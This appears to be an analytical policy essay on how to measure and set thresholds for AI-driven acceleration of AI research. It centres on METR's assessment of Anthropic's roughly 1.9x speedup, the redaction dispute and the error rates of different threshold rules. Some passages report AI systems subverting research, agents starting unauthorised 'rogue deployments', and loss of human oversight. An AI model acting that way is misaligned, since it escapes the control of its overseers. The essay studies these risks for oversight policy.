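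METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It recommended larger samples, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 percent. It also objected to inferring the risk from the survey, because AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and progress could then accelerate enormously even if no researcher could be replaced. For a speedup threshold, this problem is more serious than the flaws in the survey's design, since even a perfect answer to Anthropic's question would not give a speedup multiple.

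### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* contains a much wider set of metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. Some measure what AI can do, for example through its results on research tasks or controlled trials that compare people working with and without it. Others cover how a company is organised, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of its research budget spent on capital such as chips rather than on staff.

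Much of the list is about oversight. Chan and colleagues want companies to record where they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions AI systems have, how often the systems try to subvert the research process, and how well reviewers catch errors. They also want separate figures for safety research and capabilities research, because the danger is greater if AI speeds up only capabilities research.

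They stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful together. For instance, a rise in the use of AI for important decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time. Using several metrics is sensible for a company trying to understand itself, but it doesn't produce the single number that an average requires.

Their proposal for confidential reporting to governments has the same limit. The metrics they consider most promising for it are AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share of research spending. An official could combine these across the industry and still not know how fast any developer's models were improving.

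Bodkin and colleagues also point out that nobody has established what value of these metrics means too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI publish several of them without saying what level would make them slow down. Bodkin and colleagues would instead have independent auditors ask researchers to explain, without help from AI, work they were responsible for, and stop development of that work if nobody could. Such an audit would catch a loss of human understanding even at a company whose research had not sped up.

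### What comparable figures would require

The figures can't be averaged until every company measures against the same baseline period, and at present neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses a single baseline even for its own figures. Anthropic compares code output with 2021–2024 and measures its automation index from February 2026. OpenAI compares code with the years before 2025, task success with March 2026, and agent hours with May.

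Measuring all developers over the same period would not remove every distortion. A company that makes up lost ground, as Meta did in April 2026, can show a large speedup without any help from AI. If Meta's speedup were 3 and four other developers each had a speedup of 1.2, the average would be 1.56 instead of 1.2. Either the baseline has to be long enough to even out the effect of one bad model, or the protocol has to measure all developers against the field's past rate of progress.

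Companies would also have to use the same index. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which a developer can compute for any model that assigns probabilities to text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the company's log-perplexity values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a more recent model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

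Perplexity would be a poor basis for a speedup multiple, though. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning. Anyone who used those years as the baseline would divide by a rate of progress close to zero, so a moderate improvement afterwards would appear as an enormous speedup. Scores also depend on the test text and how a model splits text into pieces, so developers would have to standardise both.

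The ECI covers more of what models can do, but Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their own version. A protocol could have all developers run the same private tests on their old and new models. It would need to date each model by the end of its training, not by its release.

Unreleased models have to count, because they do much of the research. A protocol would also have to stop companies from switching between existing and expected models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic said on 9 November that its newest released model did not meet its doubling threshold, then declared the next day that the company had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the first statement is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But an average that combined Anthropic's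 forecast with other companies' measurements would be meaningless.

If the threshold counts only AI-attributable speedup, companies need a shared way to separate AI's contribution from other causes. OpenAI says its perplexity improved steeply in 2026 mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly because of automation. Suppose two companies each had a total speedup of 2, and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration at one and 30 percent at the other. Their AI-attributable speedups would be 1.8 and 1.3.

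Researchers' accounts of where ideas came from could help developers measure AI's contribution. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra they described working some out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Companies have to judge how much of that improvement to attribute to AI, and two companies could easily disagree.

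An outside auditor would therefore have to apply the same method to every developer, and would need extensive access. According to a summary reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material METR received from Anthropic included scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. An auditor who had compute figures from only one of two developers could not measure their speedups the same way.

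The auditor must also be free to publish the result. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review. It didn't, but METR said it wanted future arrangements to allow only redactions. A speedup multiple reveals less than the evidence behind it, but publishing it could still harm a company's interests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that even publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. If companies won't accept publication, the auditor could give each multiple to a government in confidence.

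### Developers missing from the average

Even perfectly comparable figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave out Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. How far this distorts an average depends on how different the missing developers are and how much weight they should have:

$$\bar{S}_{\text{reporting}} - \bar{S}_{\text{all}} = m\,(\bar{S}_{\text{reporting}} - \bar{S}_{\text{missing}})$$

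Each *S* with a bar is a mean speedup, and *m* is the missing developers' share of the total weight. Suppose the three reporting companies had a mean speedup of 1.9. If the other five had speedups between 1 and 2, the unweighted mean for all eight could be from 1.34 to 1.96. Weighting by computing power would narrow the range if the missing developers had little of it, but outsiders know only roughly how much they have.

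The error can go in either direction. In the invented example with five developers, the true mean is 1.44. If only A and B report, the reported mean is 1.8. An overestimate like this seems likely when reporting is voluntary, because the companies that use AI most in their research have the most reason to measure their speedup. If everyone except B reports, the reported mean is 1.25. B might not report because it doesn't want competitors to know its speedup, or because it would face new duties if the average crossed the threshold.

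A government could respond by entering every silent developer at the threshold value of 2. E, whose real speedup is 1.1, would then have a good reason to report, because its silence would raise the mean to 1.62. But B, the developer the government most needs to hear from, could still lower the mean by not reporting, because entering it at 2 instead of 2.2 would bring the mean down to 1.40.

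## The November 2026 case: one developer near 2x, all developers at a lower figure

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR worked from 12 August to 29 October and published two reports on 5 November, one on the speedup and one on what Anthropic had told the public about it. The estimated speedup for Anthropic was close to 2. Another estimate, covering models from all developers, was 1.4. Whether AI research had reached a threshold of 2 therefore depended on whether one counted Anthropic alone or all developers.

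### What METR could see

According to the passages Zvi quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores with METR, along with forecasts of a future model's performance, records crediting progress to particular staff members, and internal documents about research contributions AI had made on its own. The roughly 15 interviews covered a wide range of agreed subjects but left out especially sensitive ones. Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring research acceleration met METR often, gathered data for it and ran analyses. METR could hardly have managed without them, but it therefore relied partly on Anthropic's employees to interpret the company's data.

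The unreleased models' scores mattered most. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. An unreleased model from 2022 extended the record further back. Zvi notes that with released models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and otherwise kept to its old rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out.

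KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's staff did not expect a doubling at the outset. METR explains, in a part of its report that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would have been surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. Most of the staff on the project now think the pace has roughly doubled, though they still disagree. Zvi adds that Greenblatt, whose formula converts uplift into speedup, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

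### Around twice as fast

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on these scores, interviews and evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range makes sense because the confidence interval allows for scatter in the scores but not for the chance that the index is a poor measure of progress.

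We can't tell from either range whether Anthropic had passed 2. If we treat the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio was above 2 is about 40 percent. That would already meet a threshold that required only a serious possibility of a doubling, but we would need more data to meet one that required statistical confidence.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published some weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more, below both the 1.7 published with Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9. The rising estimates could mean that research was still accelerating, or just that a bend in a trend is easier to measure once there are more points after it.

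There are few data points. In the spring, Anthropic had put its older trend at 13.6 AECI points a year, using eight models. If that was the baseline, 1.9 times the old pace means about 26 points in a year, and a three-point error in the newest score would move a simple ratio of the two rates by 0.2, enough to raise it above 2 or lower it to 1.7. METR's estimate should be steadier because its fitted trend spreads such an error over several models, but the series after October 2025 covers only a year.

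Relying on one index that favours easily checked tasks is a bigger weakness, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. It also lists evidence that points the other way, including that some growth rates had recently risen again and that AECI growth has at times understated the growth in a model's real-world effects. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

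### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in scores. Anthropic used more computing power each year, but the rate of growth did not increase. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains well why it has lasted.

METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Its guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration therefore applies to October 2026, whereas the 1.9 is an average over the preceding year. The earlier estimate of 1.7 for the AI-attributable speedup applied the 80 percent to that average, so it is a generous estimate of AI's effect. If AI's average share over the year was 60 percent, the AI-attributable speedup was about 1.5.

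If AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, the total speedup would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part alone to reach 2. That total is within METR's interval, so even the stricter test could have been met. But outsiders have little basis for judging the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

### What the 1.4 measures

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate was 1.4 once it included models from all developers. That description suggests METR ran a single calculation with more models in it, rather than averaging across the frontier.

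Such figures can differ widely, as an invented example with two companies shows. Company P used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, so its speedup is 1.9. Its only rival, Q, has always gained 14, so its speedup is 1 and the mean is 1.45. If P was four points behind Q when it sped up, it finishes the next year one point ahead. The best score rises by 15 points that year, 1.07 times the old rate of 14. In the year after that, P leads throughout and the best score rises by 19 points, 1.36 times the old rate.

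So a speedup of 1.9 at one company can appear as roughly 1.4 for the frontier, even when that company now leads, because the frontier used to move faster than the company did. Some evidence suggests this happened with Anthropic. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate as one reason its 1.9 may be too high. In the public ECI scores for February to November 2025, the frontier rose 28 percent faster than Anthropic's best score, and dividing 1.9 by 1.28 gives about 1.5. This is only a rough check because the index and the months differ from METR's, but a slow start at Anthropic could account for most of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4.

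Unreleased models could also account for some of the gap. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it presumably had to use released models for the other developers. Suppose a rival also doubled its pace in October 2025 but released each model three months after finishing it. Its public scores over the next twelve months would reflect three months at the old pace and nine at the new one, for a measured speedup of 1.75. Release delays alone would lower that figure to 1.4 only if they lasted more than seven months, which seems unlikely given that OpenAI held back o3 for about four.

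Or the other developers may have sped up less. A single figure of 1.4 is consistent with all three explanations, but their implications differ. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its 1.9 overstates how unusual its research has become. If rivals have much better models that they haven't released, the whole field may be near 2 without outsiders knowing. If rivals have barely accelerated, Anthropic could be starting to pull away from them.

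### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic had been estimating its own speedup since the spring, and its early estimates depended heavily on the breakpoint, the date when the old trend is assumed to have ended. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's eight earlier models. The new pace was 3.6 times the old one with a breakpoint two months before that model, 1.9 times with one six months before, and 1.4 times with one a full year before. Anyone could therefore have found or avoided a doubling by choosing the date. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the old line, but it didn't change the calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't raise Anthropic's best score.

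The August *Risk Report* gave Anthropic's position before METR's results. Anthropic published it on 14 August, but it covered the company only up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the report's claim that AI assistance had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

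This comparison differs from METR's, which measures Anthropic's present pace against its past one. If new ideas are getting harder to find, research without AI would have slowed down. If it would now run at 0.8 times its old pace, a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace would be moving at about 2.4 times the pace it could manage without AI. It would cross Anthropic's August line well before it doubled its old pace.

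METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It compared the public report with a private version and with other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). METR had disagreed with Anthropic once before, in May, when METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and METR's publication, and a company moving at twice its old pace makes more than seven months of baseline progress in that time.

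Anthropic changed its position in the first half of November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. That same week, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

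Cotra thought it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She bases her argument on the July edition of Anthropic's policy, which by her summary has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

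On this reading, AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but its own contribution needn't reach 2x, so METR's figures of "around twice" and 80 percent would be enough. The policy phrase Kwa quotes, an "AI-attributable doubling", is easier to read as requiring AI's contribution alone to reach 2x, which at METR's 80 percent share would take a total speedup of 2.25. The baseline is also open to dispute. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20 percent above its average for March 2024 to October 2025, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. If AI was already helping a good deal by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true multiple is higher.

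On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. On 10 November, as Zinner describes, it declared the threshold met based on expected models and its overall pace of research. The same day, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic amended its prospectus again to offer shares at $70 to $78, which would value it at up to $1.02 trillion.

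The declaration's timing is some reason for caution. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a prospectus leaves out, so a company about to sell shares has a motive to declare a threshold early. Claiming that AI has doubled the pace of research may also attract buyers. Neither motive makes the declaration false, and METR's figures support it reasonably well, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast about models that don't exist yet. METR had seen forecasts for one future model and found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data likely to stop progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and says it isn't confident in that conclusion.

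On 5 November McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering its speed of progress, its standing under the policy and new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. The policy requires security and monitoring measures once the threshold is crossed, but it doesn't require the company to slow down. Anthropic did not present the delay to its next frontier model as a consequence of crossing the threshold.

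### The dispute over redaction

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

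Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. But other researchers could have debated it. Now they can dispute the AECI trend and the choice of baseline, but not the evidence that METR considered stronger.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were also commercially sensitive, and that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about.

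This argument has some merit. In the model of diffusion, a detailed report would shorten *T*. If the report raised the speedup at four other developers from 1.2 to 1.9, the acceleration would spread from one company to the whole frontier.

The argument is about protecting methods, though, so it justifies withholding some of METR's findings better than others. The total speedup reveals little about how Anthropic achieved it, and Anthropic let METR publish that figure with its range. AI's share of the speedup is harder to support without revealing methods, because any convincing case for 80 percent has to show where in the research AI helped and how much. A threshold that counts only AI-attributable speedup therefore depends on the evidence a company has most reason to withhold. The commercial and safety motives would also lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one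 mattered.

Zvi wants Congress to read the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. An official who understood the report and kept it confidential could check METR's reasoning without giving competitors a roadmap.

Anthropic has been less restrictive elsewhere. It could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, but it redacted nothing. That is weak evidence of openness about research speed, because the three reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report and had far fewer secrets to reveal.

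The terms for later work are better. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an arrangement that gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover. Model architecture and customer data stay off limits. McCandlish says the assessment of research speed was separate from this arrangement and began well before it, so the improved terms did not apply to the 1.9 figure.

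### Which rules would have fired

Suppose that each rule had been in force in the autumn of 2026 with a threshold of 2.

| Rule | Figure | Threshold of 2 | On whose word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-developer, measured growth in scores | 1.9 | Not met | METR |
| Any-developer, overall judgement | About 2 | Met on 5 November, if "about" is enough | METR |
| Any-developer, expected progress included | 2 or more | Met on 10 November | Anthropic |
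| Any-developer, AI-attributable part only | About 1.7 at most | Not met | METR's best guess |
| Leading-developer | Anthropic's, if it was ahead | Undecided | Nobody has ranked the unreleased models |
| Frontier average | None | Unknown | Every developer would have to report |
| Frontier pace | 1.4, if that is what the estimate measures | Not met | METR, as Bot Mutiny reports it |

The any-developer rule gives four answers because 1.9 is so close to 2 that the result depends on the details of the wording. A legislator who wanted the rule to cover Anthropic in this position would do better to set the threshold at 1.5 than to argue over the meaning of "observe or expect". The date the threshold was met also depends on who decides. Anthropic said in August that it had not been met. METR judged that the July models had plausibly met it, but could say so only in November. Because the threshold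 was Anthropic's own, crossing it created duties only for Anthropic.

Applying the leading-developer rule requires first establishing which developer was leading. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's three recent internal models as better than any the public has seen, which would put Anthropic ahead of every released model in October. OpenAI also has unreleased models, and no outsider has compared the two sets. If Anthropic was ahead, this rule would have given the same result as the any-developer rule. If OpenAI was ahead, applying the rule would have required a speedup figure for OpenAI, which OpenAI has not published.

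The average speedup across the frontier is unknown, but it was very probably below 2. Suppose the average gives equal weight to Anthropic and the seven other developers whose public lags can be estimated from Epoch AI's scores. If Anthropic were at 1.9, the other seven would need a mean speedup of just over 2 for the overall average to reach 2. If their mean were 1.2 instead, the overall average would be 1.29. Even if Anthropic were at 3, the top of METR's range, the others would still need a mean of about 1.86 for the overall average to reach 2.

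The frontier's pace would have stayed below the threshold for some time. If the 1.4 figure does measure that pace, and if the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 comes entirely from Anthropic having been slower in the past, then with Anthropic leading, the frontier would reach 2 only when Anthropic's own speedup reached about 2.7.

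## What errors each rule makes, and which harms it catches

Anthropic's speedup in 2026 was so close to the threshold of 2 that chance could have determined whether it crossed. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Measurement errors affect every rule, but how often they lead to a wrong decision depends on how many developers the rule includes and how it combines their results.

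The speedups in the following calculations are invented, but the size of the error is realistic. METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.3.

### False alarms

Suppose five developers all have a true speedup of 1.5, an assessor measures each one with a standard error of 0.3, and the threshold is 2. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, each developer has about a 5 percent chance of a measured speedup above 2. The chance that at least one of the five crosses is

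$$1-(1-0.048)^5 \approx 0.22$$

An any-developer rule would therefore give a false alarm in 22 percent of such rounds. Under a frontier-average rule, the errors mostly cancel out. The standard error of the mean is 0.3/√5, or 0.13, so the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 10,000.

More frequent measurement makes false alarms more common. If the assessor measured all five developers every quarter with independent errors each time, the any-developer rule would have a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, successive measurements would share much of their data, so the chance would be lower.

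A leading-developer rule has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if errors in measuring the speedup don't affect the ranking. But a new model that scores too high makes its developer look both faster and further ahead. When several developers are nearly level, the apparent leader will often be the one whose score is most overestimated, and the chance of a false alarm rises towards 22 percent.

Frontier pace has a related problem, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose one developer used to be clearly ahead and five are now level. The best measured score will then exceed their true level by 1.16 standard errors on average. On the ECI, where the 90 percent intervals are about six points wide, that error is roughly two points. At 14 points a year, it would look like nearly two months of progress even if no model had improved.

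A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real speedups. Raising it from 2 to 2.2 would cut the any-developer rule's false alarm rate from 22 percent to 5 percent. But a developer whose true speedup is 2.2 would then cross the threshold only 50 percent of the time, down from 75 percent.

### Missed alarms

Now suppose one developer has a true speedup of 2.5 and the other four are at 1.2. The mean is 1.46, so a frontier-average rule would almost certainly miss the fast developer. An any-developer rule would catch it 95 percent of the time. A leading-developer rule would catch it just as often if the fast developer had the best models, but otherwise would almost never be triggered.

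Averages work much better when everyone speeds up together. If all five developers were at 2.3, the mean would cross the threshold 99 percent of the time, while the leader's measurement alone would cross it 84 percent of the time.

| True speedups | Any-developer rule fires | Leading-developer rule fires | Frontier-average rule fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five at 1.5 | 22% | 5% | 0.01% |
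| One at 2.5, four at 1.2 | 95% | 95% if the fast one leads, 0.4% if not | Under 0.01% |
| All five at 2.3 | Over 99% | 84% | 99% |
| All five at 1.5, each overstated by 0.3 | 77% | 25% | 7% |

### Errors that every developer shares

In the last row, the measurement method overstates every developer's speedup. Averaging doesn't remove this shared error, and adding more developers would only reduce the random error around it. The average still gives fewer false alarms than the other rules, but its chance of a false alarm rises from 0.01 percent to 7 percent. If the method overstated every speedup by 0.5, the average would give a false alarm half the time.

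Some of the problems with METR's estimate for Anthropic could affect every company. An index that favours easily checked tasks could exaggerate progress everywhere, and a slow period for the whole field would give every developer a low baseline. If researchers everywhere overestimate how much AI helps them, staff surveys at five companies will all repeat the mistake.

Speedup estimates also depend on the statistical method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices. Using one method for all developers would make their speedups comparable, but the estimates would share that method's errors. An assessor can guard against these errors by checking the estimates with a different kind of evidence, such as controlled trials or records of completed work.

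Other errors affect some developers more than others. One possible reason METR gave for its lower estimate of 1.4 across all developers is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Unequal tuning would distort the ranking that a leading-developer rule depends on, even if each company's speedup were accurate.

### Matching the rule to the harm

Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others describe three dangers of automated AI research in a paper that Infocom summarises. People could lose oversight of the research, a small lead could give one company or country decisive power, and AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt. Each danger depends on a different feature of the field, so no single rule is best for all three.

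Loss of oversight can begin at any developer. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work. The amount of work people have to follow can grow much faster than the research speedup. Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers' labour four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress, and perhaps ten times to keep it doubled as the easy improvements run out. Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5. On either estimate, staff at a company at 2x must keep track of several times as much research, whether or not the company has the best models. An any-developer rule suits this danger, and it should count only the AI-attributable speedup, because extra chips don't shift research from people to AI in the same way.

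A speedup of 2 is a late warning, though. Months before Anthropic declared a doubling, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but did not think they could make these deployments very hard to shut down. Developers therefore need basic monitoring at any speed, and a speedup threshold can only determine when they need more.

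Concentration of power depends on the leader's speedup and its margin over rivals. A leader at 2x whose nearest rival is at 1.9x pulls ahead by only 1.2 baseline months a year, while a leader at 1.8x whose rivals are at 1x pulls ahead by 9.6. A leading-developer rule with a threshold of 2x would be triggered only in the first case, though the second is more worrying. A better rule for this danger would also consider the size of the lead and how fast it is growing. An average can even move in the wrong direction, rising when the lead stops growing. If four rivals at 1x caught up with the pace of a leader at 2x, the mean would rise from 1.2x to 2x.

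Society's time to adapt depends mainly on how fast the frontier moves. Suppose hospitals need two years to prepare for a kind of cyberattack that would arrive in two years at the old pace. If the frontier moves twice as fast, they have only one year, no matter which company caused the speedup or whether it came from AI or new data centres. The frontier-wide rule should therefore count the total speedup.

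Nobody has established what pace would be too fast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what a threefold acceleration would do to society. METR was so unsure of the effects that it asked about very broad signs of upheaval, such as unprecedented rises or falls in global energy use and a higher risk of Covid-scale disasters.

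Frontier pace can also miss changes that matter to the public. A general index may hide faster progress in one dangerous field. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, which amount to 3.3-fold and 5.3-fold growth over a year. Frontier pace also doesn't show when criminals can get a model as good as the best one. If open-weight models went from seven months behind the frontier to four, attackers would have each new capability three months sooner, even with no change in frontier pace.

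### A fast developer far behind

Suppose a developer is 36 baseline months behind the leader and has a speedup of 2.5, while the leader has a speedup of 1.2. An any-developer rule would impose the strictest duties on the developer that is behind, but this would achieve little. At constant speeds, that developer would need almost 28 months to catch up, and until then it would neither raise the frontier nor threaten the leader's position. Much of its speedup might also come from copying.

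A government could avoid this by counting only developers that would reach the leader within a year at current speeds. With *G* for the gap in baseline months, *s* for the follower's speedup and *r* for the leader's, the condition is

$$G < 12\,(s-r)$$

The slow starter would count only if it were within 15.6 baseline months of the leader. It is further behind than that, so the rule would ignore it. In the invented example with five developers, B would have to be within 9.6 months of A, and it would count because it is only three months behind. The leader would always count.

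This condition works for concentration of power and frontier pace, but less well for loss of oversight. A company whose own models are weak can do its research with a stronger model that it rents or downloads, and might then lose control of agents far more capable than anything it has built. For oversight, the test should be the capability of the models doing the company's research, whoever made them.

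### Objections to the rules

An any-developer rule can place the heaviest burden on the most candid company. In November 2026, Anthropic was the only developer with a published outside estimate of its speedup, so it alone would have faced new duties, even if a more secretive rival had been moving faster. A company could also easily avoid the threshold by not looking for a speedup, since even a company that looks can notice one late. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

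The remedy is to make every frontier developer measure its speedup. Hinton and his co-authors want auditors inside the companies and compulsory reporting of several indicators, including the pace of progress and the share of research that AI does. Fist and colleagues also worry about putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, but they would let companies decide whether to publish figures on research automation, and would legally require disclosure only on matters such as risk management and incidents. An any-developer rule would be hard to combine with this approach, because a company could avoid its duties by not publishing its figures.

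Confidential reporting to the government would solve part of the problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Lawmakers could add a speedup figure to those summaries. They could also give developers less reason to hide a high figure by having the first crossing of the threshold trigger only an outside check, with heavier duties to follow if the check confirmed it.

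Another objection is that restraint by one company achieves little if its rivals continue. Suppose the leader is three baseline months ahead of a rival progressing at 1.4x, and the leader stops. The best score stays flat for about two months, then rises again at the rival's pace. Anthropic's policy reflects this problem by separating the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Companies might accept a joint slowdown more readily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for one, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

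The objection is weak when applied to measures that keep a company's own research under control, such as Anthropic's plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. When one developer crosses the threshold, that should therefore trigger duties that are useful even if only one company performs them.

A leading-developer rule needs a ranking that everyone accepts, and the lead can change within weeks. The ranking may also be wrong on the day it is made. In September, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by so little that, if the errors in the two scores are independent, there is nearly a 40 percent chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model. An outside assessor may be reluctant to publish a ranking. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, partly because its work depends on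 good relations with them.

When scores are close, a government could treat every developer within a set margin of the top score as a leader. It could also keep each one on the list for a fixed term, such as a year, to deal with rapid changes. In September, a margin of about four points would have covered only Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule would then be an any-developer rule for a small group. It would still miss a fast developer just outside the group, so the margin would have to be wider for a developer that is closing the gap quickly.

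An average can obscure one fast developer, especially when there are many slow ones. With nine others at 1.2 instead of four, one company at 2.5 would bring the mean only to 1.33. Weighting by computing power helps if the fast developer is also large, but even if that company had half the total weight, the mean would be only 1.85.

A frontier average also requires every company to take part. METR let companies leave its pilot assessment without any announcement until they approved the use of their confidential information. All four stayed, but under a frontier-average rule any of them could have made the average incomplete by leaving. It would be safer to use the average as evidence of general acceleration and not to let a low average excuse any company from its duties.

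### Combining the rules in stages

The rules can be combined so that an uncertain signal has modest consequences and a well-supported one has larger ones.

| Event | Consequence | Who is affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One developer's measured speedup reaches 2 | An outside check | That developer |
| The check confirms the speedup | Stronger security, monitoring and reporting | That developer |
| A check confirms a second developer, or frontier pace reaches 1.5 | Measures to slow or redirect the riskiest research | All frontier developers |

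If five developers each have a true speedup of 1.5, there is a 22 percent chance that measurement error puts at least one of them over the first line. If the outside check has the same standard error of 0.3 but independent errors, the chance that any of them wrongly receives new duties falls to about 1 percent. The check also misses some real cases. A developer with a true speedup of 2.5 would be flagged at both stages 91 percent of the time, and one with a true speedup of 2.2 only 56 percent of the time.

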